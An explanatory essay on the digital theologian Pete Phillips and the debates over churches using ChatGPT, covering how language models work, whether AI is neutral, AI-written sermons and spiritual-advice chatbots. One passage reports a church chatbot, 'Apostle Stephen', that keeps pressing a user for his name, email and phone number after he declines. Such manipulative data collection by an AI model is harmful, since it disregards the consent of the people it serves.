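# Pete Phillips on how churches should respond to ChatGPT and generative AI

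## Who Pete Phillips is and where he has written about AI

Pete Phillips is a British Methodist minister and New Testament scholar who helped found digital theology, the academic study of how digital technology and Christian theology affect each other. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has told churches that AI is a useful tool with serious dangers, and that it cannot replace a minister. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation, and the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request.

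Phillips's record on generative AI is limited to one essay that he wrote before ChatGPT and later reworked, a few remarks to a reporter, and some recent events. Most of his published work is about the Bible, first as an ancient text and later as something people read on screens.

### From John's Gospel to digital theology

Phillips supervises research students at Wesley House, a college in Cambridge. His profile there, *Peter Phillips*, lists a 1987 degree in Latin and Greek from Aberystwyth, a master's in biblical studies from Bristol and a 2004 doctorate from Sheffield on the prologue of John's Gospel, which begins "In the beginning was the Word". He did church work alongside his studies. In *Peter Phillips*, his own account for The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, he says he served as a circuit minister (one who looks after a group of local Methodist churches) in the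 East Midlands, then taught New Testament at Cliff College, a Methodist college in Derbyshire. He was also secretary to the Methodist Church's Faith and Order Committee, which deals with doctrine.

He moved to St John's College, Durham, in 2008 to build a research programme called CODEC, at first part-time alongside the Faith and Order job. According to his Durham University staff profile, *Dr Peter Phillips*, CODEC became a full research centre of the university in July 2015 and he became its full-time director. But in their history of the centre in *Defining Digital Theology*, Phillips, Schiefelbein-Guerrero and Kurlberg (2019) put its formal beginning in 2014. CODEC studied biblical literacy, preaching and digital culture. It also spent three years building an online portal of discipleship resources with more than 600 providers, but closed it at the end of 2017 because too few people visited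 it.

That same year CODEC admitted its first students to a master's degree in digital theology. Phillips told Adeogun, in *World's first MA in Digital Theology being offered at Durham University*, that the course would cover how theology might help form digital culture and protect people from it.

By January 2022 he was head of digital theology at Premier, a British Christian media group. He also ran and taught a master's in the subject at Spurgeon's College, a Baptist college in London. Premier Christianity, the group's magazine, describes the Spurgeon's degree as the first of its kind in the world, which seems to conflict with Premier's earlier headline about Durham.

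Phillips is now back at Cliff College. The college's *Appointment of Rev Dr Peter Phillips* announces a part-time post in which he leads a new Centre for Digital Theology, Mission and Practice and supervises some students who transferred from Spurgeon's. The announcement is undated but almost certainly from autumn 2025, because it comes just after a report on the 2025 gathering of 3Generate, a Methodist youth event, in the college's *Latest news*. The college's staff page, *Rev Dr Peter Phillips*, confirms the post.

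Durham and Spurgeon's College still list him in other jobs that seem current. Durham describes him as director of CODEC, though he now holds an honorary fellowship there that runs to 31 July 2027. Spurgeon's describes him as programme director.

### Whom he speaks for

Phillips is a Methodist, and his modest links with the Church of England don't make him an Anglican spokesman on AI. According to his Durham profile, he has worked with the Church's Digital Team. CCX, an Anglican organisation that supports new churches, has a contributor page for him, *Peter Phillips*, with a short biography but no talk or article on AI. He also taught New Testament at Cranmer Hall, the theological college inside St John's, where Anglican clergy train alongside ministers of other churches.

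He does not speak officially for the Methodists on AI either. In 2024 the Methodist Conference, the Church's governing body, agreed to set up a group on AI after its Cambridge Circuit raised theological, pastoral and ethical concerns. The Methodist Church's *AI Working Group* page lists seven members. Phillips is not among them, although the person who now holds his old Faith and Order post is. His views on AI are best read as those of an experienced minister and academic who does not speak for any church.

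### What digital theology is

The 2019 paper, which Phillips co-wrote, contains his fullest definition of digital theology. He and his co-authors first distinguish it from the older field of digital religion. Researchers in digital religion mostly use sociological methods to describe what believers do online and what it means to them, whereas digital theologians ask questions about God. For example, a sociologist might study who took communion over Zoom during the pandemic and why, while a theologian would ask whether God consecrates bread on a kitchen table fifty miles from the priest.

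Phillips and colleagues then set out four levels of the field, which they label DT1 to DT4:

- DT1 is the use of digital technology to teach ordinary theology, as when a seminary puts its courses online.
- DT2 is theological research that digital tools make possible. One of their examples is a researcher who used social media to find new churches that conventional surveys could then study.
- DT3 brings theology and digital culture to bear on each other, so that a scholar asks both what Christian doctrine implies for life online and what life online does to the doctrine. CODEC aimed to work here.
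- DT4 is ethical criticism of technology from scripture and Christian tradition. The authors call it "prophetic", in the biblical sense of calling the powerful to account.

The paper mentions AI only in passing. The authors reasonably expected a surge of theological writing about it, and they noted that software could already find far more literary allusions between texts than human readers do. They also raised the DT3 question of whether an AI outside human control would see any need for forgiveness or salvation. In his later essays for churchgoers, Phillips mostly leaves that question alone and stays close to the DT4 concerns about bias, surveillance and the concentration of wealth.

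Phillips returned to the definition of digital theology in an article for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, which he lists as related research at the end of the revised essay. He adapts a phrase from the eleventh-century theologian Anselm to define digital theology as "faith seeking understanding in a digital age". The article grew out of a talk he gave in the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and does not discuss chatbots in church.

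Its real subject is information. John's prologue calls Christ the Logos, or Word, and Phillips asks whether Christians might think of the Logos as information that gives the world its form. He finds the idea promising but objects to the theologian Niels Gregersen's version, in which God already includes the whole material world. Phillips argues that this makes it hard to explain why God needed to be born as a particular person in Palestine.

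Phillips discusses AI only in passing. He cites the scholar Kate Crawford on the mining of rare minerals for computers, and asserts that server farms produce more carbon emissions than aviation. He is also uneasy with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of everything as "information objects", which he reads as giving a computer program the same moral worth as a woman it acts upon. He imagines people conversing with "quasi-sentient AI", which is an odd phrase because he was telling church audiences at about the same time that computers do not think.

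### His statements on AI, in order

- January 2022: Phillips, in *Can AI bring out the best of us?*, an essay for Premier's digital arm, wrote that both words in "artificial intelligence" mislead, and asked whether Christians should be involved with it at all.
- Spring 2022: Phillips, in *Digital Practice in the Public Square?*, a response for a conference on faith and digital work, urged the church to bring "pro-human" ethics into the development of technology.
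- Summer 2022: he gave the talk behind the *Zygon* article at the Science and Religion Forum in Birmingham.
- 2023 or later: Phillips, in *Artificial intelligence*, a reworking of the January 2022 essay for the website christianity.org.uk, brought in ChatGPT and wrote that nothing about AI is inherently bad.
- December 2023: interviewed by Hobbs, in *Clergy ranked in top 20 jobs most exposed to AI*, for Premier Christian News, he said that AI could help a great deal with church administration but could not replace a minister's human touch.
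- June 2026: the University of Zurich's *Joint Program* lists him as a panellist on "The story of Digital Theology", at an online conference joined to a workshop on the church and AI.
- Summer 2026: Phillips wrote an article for the Singaporean Christian website Salt&Light, inviting readers to "wrestle with this alongside me" at two sessions on AI and the church community in August.

Some of these dates are inferred. The conference response is undated, but in it Phillips mentions Russia's blocking of Instagram, which happened in March 2022. The interview page is also undated, so its date comes from a reprint by Matters India (2023), datelined 1 December. The revised essay's date is the least certain. It cites the *Zygon* article as "Spring 2023", so it probably dates from that year at the earliest, and it could be older or newer than the interview. Much of its text is unchanged from January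 2022, including the numbers from an image search that Phillips says he has "just checked", so not all of it is a fresh response to ChatGPT.

Two other recent projects are partly or wholly the work of Phillips's colleagues. Phillips edited *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Theology*, a large collection, with Jonas Kurlberg and Alexander Chow. Chow and Kurlberg wrote the introduction, and the University of Birmingham's record for one chapter, *Ecology and the Digital*, listed 9 July 2026 as the expected publication date. Kurlberg was one of three organisers of CCCT's workshop *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics*, held in Cambridge in January 2026. According to the Church Times, the workshop centred on a study in which academics working with the Bible Society put six questions to secular and Christian chatbots.

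### How a language model produces text

Phillips has described how ChatGPT writes on two occasions. In the revised essay he explains that it learns from similar material on the web and then checks which word would normally follow the previous one. To Hobbs he put it more bluntly: all these models can do is put one word after another. The biblical scholar Christoph Heilig offers a similar summary. Language models, writes Heilig, in *Digital Reformation*, generate text from the sequence of most probable words. (He credits GPT-4 as his co-author.)

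These accounts are roughly right about what comes out. Phillips's version in the essay goes wrong on what goes in.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that its developers train to predict how a passage of text continues. The training software compares each prediction with the real continuation in a very large body of text, called the training data. It then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developers train the model further on good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it.

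The request that a person types is called a prompt. The model uses the prompt and whatever it has written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which can be a whole word or part of one. The software picks one, usually a very probable one, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Suppose the text so far is "The Lord is my". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

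| Next word | With no other text before it | After a prompt asking for Psalm 27 |
|---|---|---|
| shepherd | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| light | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| strength | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| all other words | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The last four words are the same in both columns, but the earlier request changes the probabilities, because Psalm 27 opens with "The Lord is my light" and the more famous Psalm 23 with "The Lord is my shepherd". The model estimates P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the next word given all the words before it, up to the limit of text it can take in at once. Phillips's description corresponds to P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁), the probability given only the previous word. A program that used only "my" would have no basis for ranking "shepherd" above "mother", and it could not keep to the subject of a sermon for a whole sentence.

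A probable sentence can still be false. If someone asks a model for a comforting funeral text, it might produce a graceful line and attribute it to Psalm 23, verse 9, even though the psalm has only six verses. Training makes such mistakes rarer, and a chatbot connected to a Bible database can look the verse up, but good prose is no evidence that it has done so, and a minister would still have to check the Bible.

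## What he says AI is, and whether it is a neutral tool

The line that introduces Phillips's revised essay on christianity.org.uk calls AI "a morally neutral tool". He may not have written it, since editors usually write these lines and this one refers to him in the third person. In the essay itself, Phillips never uses the word "neutral". He writes that there is "nothing inherently bad about AI", which is a weaker claim because something that isn't inherently bad can still do predictable harm as people actually build it.

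### The argument of the revised essay

Phillips thinks that AI is, for now, "a series of helpful subroutines to make us more productive", like the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Word or the automated checkout at Tesco. He sees tool use as a normal part of life in God's creation, for humans and other creatures, and believes God gave humans the intelligence to use tools especially well. He credits "some theologians" with the idea that people are co-creators with God, taking what God has made and shaping it into something of their own. With their tools, people grow more food, make roads safer and help disabled people to live.

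Phillips says ChatGPT is likewise "a tool doing the job it has been trained to do", whether it produces an essay on the painter Mondrian, an act of worship or a short computer program. His one reservation at this stage is that people might turn to the computer too quickly when God gave them so much creativity of their own.

The co-creator idea gives Christians a reason to think well of toolmaking, but it doesn't help them decide which tools to welcome, since people have also shaped God's creation into instruments of torture. Phillips spends most of the rest of the essay on harms, including biased data, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. He concludes that AI is "only as good, or bad, as its coder", or as the material it learns from.

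That sentence leaves out the user. A morally neutral tool is neither good nor bad in itself, and gets its moral character from the people who make and use it. Defenders of neutrality usually stress how a tool is used, pointing out that a hammer can build a house or break a skull, but Phillips stresses how it is made. If he is right, then even if AI in general is neutral, a particular chatbot already has a moral character before a church starts using it. A well-meaning vicar who asks a badly trained model a fair question may still get an unfair answer.

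### What changed after ChatGPT

Almost none of this defence appears in the January 2022 essay. In that version, Phillips described AI as machine learning, gave some useful examples (climate prediction, new antibiotics, Google Maps) and some alarming ones, and asked whether Christians should be involved at all. He answered only indirectly, by printing a bishop's list of principles for AI. Phillips added the passages on tools, co-creators and "nothing inherently bad" in the revised version, along with the material on ChatGPT.

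He also became more worried. In 2022 he thought the machine takeovers of films like *Terminator* were "a long way down the road", and he linked them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This conflates AGI with machine takeover, since such a system need not be hostile. In the revised essay AGI may arrive "perhaps one day soon", and he doesn't explain the change. The new date matters to his argument because he calls AI a set of helpful subroutines only "until then", so his account of AI as a tool is temporary.

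The other new worry, which Phillips mentions in brackets, is that AI may learn from texts "stolen from the web without payment of royalties". He doesn't pursue this, though it's awkward for him. If a model is only as good as its material, and its makers took that material without paying, something is wrong with the product before anybody uses it.

The revised essay reprints his earlier evidence for racial bias without updating it. In 2022 he searched Google for "cute baby images" and counted 45 white babies among the first 50. That result is no evidence about later systems, and it was weak evidence even in 2022. He used a private browsing window and blocked cookies, but that doesn't hide a searcher's rough location, and he was presumably searching in English from Britain, where most babies are white. Google's image search also finds existing pictures, so we can learn little about generative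 AI from the result.

He cut a much better example, about software that predicts crime from police records. It is the clearest case in either essay of a tool that is only as good as its training material. Suppose that two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but the police have always sent 60% of their patrols to the first. If officers find offences in proportion to the number of patrols, the records will show 60% of the crime in the first district. Software trained on those records will send 60% of the patrols there next year, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. This can continue indefinitely even if nobody in the police force or the software company is prejudiced. Phillips described this loop, but the numbers here are invented to illustrate it.

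### Whether language models are intelligent

Phillips told Hobbs in December 2023 that scientists want people to stop using the word "intelligence" for these models. He didn't name the scientists, but he plainly agreed with them. He said that models that only put one word after another would need "another step" to become intelligent and do this creatively.

A language model writes one token at a time, but this places no obvious limit on what it can write. A preacher also says one word at a time, and in both cases the quality of the result depends on how each word is chosen.

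Producing one word at a time does not in itself prevent a program from carrying out complex computations. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) show this in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, using an extremely simple next-word predictor, a single artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The program then attaches that output to the end of the input and runs the same neuron again. The researchers proved that one neuron used in this way can reproduce any network of s such neurons, in a number of steps that grows only as s². It can therefore carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can finish in polynomial time, which covers most of what computers do in practice. This works because later steps can use the outputs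 of earlier ones. The proof requires a specially prepared input and weights chosen for each task, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT can do any particular thing.

Real models also prepare for words they have not yet written. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the first line of a rhyming couplet and altered each model's internal activity at the end of that line to push it towards a different rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the middle of the line changed along with the rhyme. The researchers also deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the ending. It supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

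How far this counts as planning is open to dispute. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that only one of the models tested, Gemma 3 27B, relied on rhyme information stored at the line break. The others kept referring back to the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues had seen much the same pattern, so the disagreement is mostly over whether looking back at "wing" while writing the next line counts as planning.

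The strongest evidence against Phillips's remark came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that its 17 million lines of code prove exactly the hypothesis and not some easier statement, and several independent checking programs accepted every step (Lean and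 Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge did part of the work. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he steered the pair towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But a program that writes one token at a time contributed new ideas to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. If that isn't creative, it's hard to say what Phillips's "another step" would be.

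In fairness to Phillips, he was speaking in 2023, when models were far weaker, and he might mean something else by intelligence. In the 2022 essay he objected to the word because it suggests something "organised and sentient", and a proof about prime numbers is no evidence that Claude feels anything. Skill at mathematics, where the software Lean can check a proof, also doesn't guarantee skill at church work such as writing prayers, which no software can check in that way. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

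In both essays, Phillips also develops an argument from Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*. He writes that nobody knows how the brain works and that it depends on the rest of the body, so he doubts that a copy of the brain alone would be intelligent. He adds that Jews and Christians value every part of the body, "not least the heart". This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot has a human sort of mind, but a poor reason to doubt that it can solve problems, because if nobody knows how intelligence works, we can't be sure it needs a body.

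The evangelical technologist Peckham (2023), in *Chat GPT*, also argues from ignorance. He says nobody can program abduction, the human ability to leap to a likely explanation, because nobody has a theory of it. But language models gain abilities through training that their developers never programmed and often can't explain. Peckham is more convincing when he warns that people will treat a chatbot as a person because it sounds like one.

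### The dispute over neutrality

Phillips also draws on Crawford for the strongest argument against calling AI neutral. He reports her view that AI is the latest form of a capitalism that extracts wealth from the earth for the rich "at the expense of everyone else". AI needs server farms and rare minerals, which miners often dig up in deplorable conditions. He also cites the technologist Aral Balkan, who complains that companies farm people for their data, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who complains that governments want data for money and power. Phillips calls these "powerful statements" and disputes none of them.

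These complaints apply before a church uses AI at all. If they're true, a minister who asks ChatGPT for a harmless prayer is using a product that others made by harmful means and that enriches its owners. Phillips can't fully accept Crawford's case and also treat the products now on sale as neutral.

His word "coder" leaves out part of the difficulty, which is that a coder works for somebody. In Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University report on interviews with 28 religious leaders in Britain. One of them, a rabbi, said that the coder's hand "is designed to generate profit" and not social cohesion. Fenton also asked "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot belonging to the Redeemed Christian Church of God, for details of congregations in Coventry. It first asked for his name, email address and phone number, and kept asking after he declined. It then led him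 through a prayer of salvation and asked for his details again. Somebody had built the chatbot to collect contacts, so it did this regardless of Fenton's intentions.

Pope Leo XIV takes the same view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. Fenton and Shannahan quote his warning that AI is never truly neutral and "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". This is close to Phillips's remark about the coder, since both men think that AI takes its moral character from people, though the pope includes investors and regulators, whom Phillips's sentence omits. The pope concludes that AI is not neutral, while Phillips's editor drew the opposite conclusion from much the same thought.

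Adam Graber, who writes about technology and spirituality, has a different objection, which would apply even to a chatbot built by good people. "We can use tech for good and bad," he told Wyatt for a 2023 Premier Christianity article, "but we can't use it in a neutral way." He argues that a technology always changes the habits of the people who use it. His example is the microphone, which let churches build larger sanctuaries for larger congregations. A worshipper who had been one of a hundred became one of a thousand, with little access to the minister, even though nobody had misused the microphone. In the same article, the Baptist minister Chris Goswami wonders how replacing pew Bibles with phone apps has affected people's view of scripture, and how contactless payment has affected their theology of giving.

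Phillips's example of the Tesco checkout illustrates Graber's point. Each shopper freely picks the shorter queue. If enough do, the shop has a reason to staff fewer tills, and a customer who liked chatting with the cashier loses that without having chosen to.

Phillips has not answered these objections in his published writing on AI. His best reply, reconstructed here from hints in the revised essay, would rely on the word "inherently". Crawford objects to how companies build and own AI today. A charity could train a model on texts it had paid for, run it on renewable electricity and give it away. That model would still be AI, but most of these complaints would not apply to it, so the faults can't belong to AI as such. Phillips comes close to this argument when he asks whether developers should program AI to avoid fossil fuels. He could add the traditional Christian belief that God made the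 world good and that evil is a corruption of good things, which would make him reluctant to call anything made from that world bad in itself. He could tell Graber that a change of habit is sometimes an improvement, as it was for people at the back who could now hear the sermon.

This reply successfully defends what Phillips wrote, but not the standfirst. A church chooses among the products companies already offer, so knowing that somebody could have built a better one doesn't help it. The reply also doesn't refute Graber's claim, which was only that the changes always come, not that they are always bad.

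### Croft's principles, and a church that uses ChatGPT

In both versions, Phillips prints a list of ten principles from Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, who sat on the House of Lords committee on AI. The principles, nicknamed the "10 Commandments of AI", are the closest Phillips comes to offering rules. According to *An Anglican Bishop in the UK Proclaims the 10 New Commandments* (2018), Croft had announced them in a speech by early March 2018, some weeks before the committee published its report.

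Croft wants AI to benefit everyone, reduce inequality, and work openly and fairly. He says it should respect privacy, and nobody should use it for crime or to undermine democracy and truth. It should support human work and creativity rather than replace them, and it should never have autonomous power to hurt or destroy. Developers should always consider the ethical consequences of what they build. He also asks governments to direct AI towards humanity's most urgent problems, and says that every citizen has a right to an education that prepares them for a world with AI.

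Phillips likes the principles because they are all "pro-human", serving people rather than technology firms. Yet at the end of the revised essay he asks, without answering, whether AI should instead protect "all life, or all intelligence". That would be a large departure from Croft.

Croft never thought the problems with AI came only from bad users. He argued in the Church Times that AI needs a better economic vision than free-market capitalism, and suggested a universal basic income. Christian Today's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* reports that he was still worried about the concentration of power in 2026, when he gave his farewell speech to the Lords. His view on this is closer to Crawford's than to the one in the standfirst.

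Most of the principles are for governments and developers, but a few apply to any parish office. For example, a church administrator might paste the week's notes into ChatGPT and ask for a notice sheet and some prayers for Sunday.

- **Privacy.** The notes mention that a named member is having treatment for cancer. Pasting them in sends a private medical fact to a technology company. Croft's own concern began with a newspaper article about a robot vacuum cleaner, as he explains in Premier Christian News' *Bishop gives 10 commandments for robots*: it maps the owner's living room with its cameras and transmits the data. The administrator can ask for a prayer for "someone in hospital" and leave the name out.
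- **Supporting human work.** A chatbot that tidies up the notices saves an hour and takes away nobody's calling. The prayers are different if a member of the congregation normally writes them. She could ask ChatGPT for ideas and still write her own prayer, but if the church drops her from the rota because the software is quicker, it has broken the principle.
- **Openness.** Croft says that AI should be "well signposted", which seems to mean that the church should tell people when it has used it.

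Premier, where Phillips used to work, is less strict on that last point. Under its AI principles, staff need not label writing that isn't credited to an individual, such as anonymous marketing copy. An unsigned notice sheet would presumably qualify. But Premier also forbids misleading its audience into thinking that an AI is a human, and lists personalised messages among its examples, so sending a chatbot's get-well message as if the minister had written it would break the rule. Qualified people must review, edit and approve all AI-assisted material before it goes out, and they remain accountable for its theology and accuracy.

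Premier also warns staff that AI tools may reflect biases "from their training and creators", which is very similar to Phillips's point about the coder and the material. But the principles don't mention him, and the idea is too common to show that he contributed to them. They do fill a gap in his essay by making users responsible for what the tool produces.

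## Sermons, pastoral care and Bible study

Phillips's clearest comments on what AI can do in ministry come from his December 2023 interview with Premier Christian News. Clergy had just come 13th out of 365 occupations in a government ranking of jobs by their exposure to AI. The ranking does not forecast redundancies, although Hobbs introduced it as a list of the professions "most at risk".

### What the ranking measures

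The ranking comes from the Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023), which has two lists of the twenty occupations most exposed to AI. One list combines ten uses of AI, from recognising images to playing chess. Clergy appear only on the other, which covers language models. Telephone salespeople top that list, and clergy come between local government administrators and university lecturers. Hobbs mistakenly put secondary school teachers just below the clergy.

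AI exposure is a score for how far the abilities a job uses overlap with what AI can do. The Department took its method from three researchers, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They used an American database that rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as written expression, mathematical reasoning and stamina. For each ability, the database gives the level that the job requires and how important the ability is to it. The researchers then asked gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website how closely each use of AI relates to each ability, and turned the answers into numbers between 0 and 1. A job's exposure to language models is:

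exposure = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Here A is the language-model rating for an ability, L and I are the level and importance of that ability in the job, and the sums run over all 52 abilities. The result is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the abilities the job needs most.

Suppose there were only two abilities: writing, with a language-model rating of 0.9, and stamina, with a rating of 0.1. If a minister's job is weighted 80% to writing and 20% to stamina, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A roofer's job, weighted 10% to writing and 90% to stamina, scores 0.18. These numbers are invented, but in the Department's actual ranking clergy come near the top, because they read, write and talk for a living, and roofers come near the bottom.

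The 52 abilities are cognitive, physical, sensory or psychomotor (such as manual dexterity). None involves dealing with people, so a minister's gift for comforting a widow can't lower the score. The gig workers' ratings also come from research published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The Department warns that a job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether AI will help people do the job or replace them. In an annex, officials used research by the International Labour Organization to list the 16 British occupations that looked easiest to automate. The list includes telephone salespeople and typists but not clergy, though the Department adds that a job can be missing from the list and still be highly exposed. The UK government's more recent *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) says the evidence can't yet answer many of the questions that matter most for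 policy.

A minister might find the ranking more useful as a list of jobs held by people in the congregation. Solicitors, credit controllers and human resources staff all rank above the clergy. Chris Goswami, the Baptist minister who now runs the AI Christian Partnership, told Mbah in *We don't want to lose the Holy Spirit* in October 2026 that the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years may be "walking with people whose jobs are being severely disrupted by AI".

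### The funeral day

Phillips told Hobbs that AI could help greatly with running a church. He said he had spent most of the day before with a bereaved family. He took a service at the crematorium, then a thanksgiving service, and went to the wake. He wondered how AI "would have coped with all of that". He supposed it "could have recited the words", but he wasn't sure it could have written the talk or socialised as he did while walking around the tables.

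The day called for words, judgement and presence, and Phillips's argument covers some of these better than others. He immediately concedes that AI could produce the set words of the service. He only doubts that it could write the talk, and he gives no reason beyond his general view that language models aren't creative.

A funeral calls for judgement before anyone starts writing. Someone has to decide whether to mention the dead man's drinking, or which of two estranged daughters to name first. At the wake, someone has to notice the brother standing by himself. Phillips gave no such details, but most ministers could supply their own. His example shows how much judgement a funeral demands, but it doesn't show that AI would do this badly.

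Phillips is most convincing on presence, since a chatbot can't walk around the tables at a wake. But his argument depends on whether AI could cope, so it gets weaker as the technology improves. He only hints at a stronger argument when he says that AI can't do away with "the human touch". A minister's company at a wake is comforting partly because someone who has also buried people chose to be there, and that would be missing even if a robot said exactly the same things. Peter Crumpler, a Church of England minister, gets closer to this in Christian Today's *Why AI is far from divine*, where he writes that AI will never know pain or grief.

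### Can AI write the sermon?

In June 2023, six months before the interview, ChatGPT wrote most of a service held in St Paul's church in Fürth during a convention of German Protestants. Wyatt reported that it produced the sermon, prayers and songs. A bearded avatar on a television screen delivered the sermon. According to Christian Today's *Should we listen to an AI sermon?*, the avatar preached about leaving the past behind, overcoming the fear of death and never losing trust in Jesus.

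The Fürth service also relied on a local theologian, who wrote the prompts and whom Adam Graber credited with the "generative spark". The service was therefore good evidence that a chatbot could fill an order of service in 2023, but not that it could do so without someone who understood what a service was for.

Goswami objected at the time that a good preacher knows the congregation, including who is suffering, what the church heard last week and where it is heading next. He told Wyatt that this was "almost impossible, at this point anyway, to do with AI". The American pastor Paul Hoffman makes the same point to Prichep in *Clergy grapple with the ethics of using AI to write sermons*, asking "Do they know about the miscarriage?" and "Do they know about the divorce?"

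An AI could take the miscarriage into account if the minister typed it in, but that would break Croft's principle on privacy, and she only knows about it because somebody trusted her enough to tell her. Phillips's funeral talk seems best understood in the same way. A good current model could probably write a decent one from two pages of notes on a visit to the family, so his doubt about the writing looks dated. But somebody still has to make the visit, and families may speak more freely to the person who will talk about their father at the funeral.

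Some clergy told Prichep that AI sermons would give them more time to be with people, including the dying. Hoffman replies that sermons are part of those relationships. Goswami had a similar worry in 2023 because he thought a minister's theological work informs the pastoral work. If they are right, a minister who saves six hours on the sermon may be less prepared for pastoral care.

How much AI a preacher uses also matters. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, asked ChatGPT for a sermon during a hard week and got 900 words in under 30 seconds. She thought it was really good, but it felt wrong, so she didn't preach it. She does use ChatGPT to start a draft or finish one with a neat conclusion. Her instinct seems to be common. In a 2024 survey of senior Protestant clergy by the research firm Barna, 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43% saw merit in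 it for preparation and research, according to Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025).

### Pope Leo and the Bishop of Leicester

Pope Leo XIV took a stricter line in February 2026, in a closed-door conversation with the clergy of Rome. Mares (2026) reported the conversation in *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*. In the published text, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) invited priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence", which is advice rather than a rule. (A homily is a sermon, usually on the Bible readings at Mass.)

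Leo gives two reasons. The first is that the brain is like a muscle and wastes away without exercise. That's a good argument against handing over the whole job, but it applies equally to reading out a sermon from a book, and it has little force against asking a chatbot to explain a Greek verb. The second reason, which Leo thinks is more important, is that giving a true homily means sharing the faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". Parishioners want to see that their priest has known and loved Jesus. A priest who reads out a chatbot's account of loving Jesus as though it were his own is giving false testimony. That objection doesn't apply to a priest who uses a chatbot to check the date of the exile in Babylon, although Leo's word "prepare" seems to cover him as well.

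*Save us from the Gospel according to Grok* (2026), a hostile column in The Spectator, makes Martyn Snow, the Anglican Bishop of Leicester, look like Leo's opposite. It claims that he finds it "OK, even admirable" for clergy to write sermons with AI, which probably overstates his view. The column followed a radio interview, which BBC Radio 4's *Archbishop AI; Sikh Kirpan; World Cup* (2026) dates to 7 June. In the more matter-of-fact account in Lynch's *Radio review* (2026), Snow said that his diocese had organised a seminar for clergy on using AI responsibly, but wouldn't say, when asked, whether an AI-written first draft of a sermon would cross a line.

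The bishop trains his clergy to use AI responsibly, so he presumably accepts that they will use it for some tasks. But he and Leo weren't responding to each other, and on this evidence they might well agree about a sermon written entirely by a chatbot.

The Spectator's columnist also argues that small uses lead to large ones. Once a priest has used AI for research, the columnist asks, "why not let the AI just finish the job?" This will surely happen to some clergy, but Carriker did the opposite, starting with a complete AI-written sermon and later using AI only to help with the opening and the ending.

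Some opponents object on more theological grounds. James Burnett, principal of Belfast School of Theology, argues in Evangelicals Now's *Should AI be used in sermons?* (2026) that a pastor who gets his sermons from ChatGPT preaches without the Holy Spirit. "God chooses broken vessels over perfect machines," he says. Carriker asks why the Spirit couldn't work through AI. That is hard for Burnett to answer, because he cites Calvin's view that a sermon becomes the Word of God only if the Spirit is added to what the preacher says. If so, many sermons by human beings fail too, and it isn't obvious why the Spirit should refuse to join a text because of how somebody drafted it.

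Phillips hasn't said what limits he would set on using AI for drafts. His remark about the funeral talk concerns what AI can do, whereas Leo and Burnett would object even if the talk were excellent.

Goswami thinks the bigger problem is what he calls "silent adoption", where churches start using AI without discussing it. His group wrote guidelines and tested them in March and April 2026 with ten churches from four denominations. The guidelines let a church use AI or refuse it, as long as it is clear about why.

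### Chatbots that give spiritual advice

Snow said more about chatbots than about sermons. His first worry in the interview was that people were taking spiritual advice from programs built on huge amounts of data scraped without any quality control. Two days earlier he had told the House of Lords that people were turning to AI companions for friendship, therapy and spiritual guidance. In that speech, printed in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester highlights importance of trust in communities during debate on AI* (2026), he said these systems are always ready to listen and "never have a bad day". He thinks this is what's wrong with them, because real relationships require people to put up with frustration, to forgive and to accept forgiveness, which he called "the muscles of social life".

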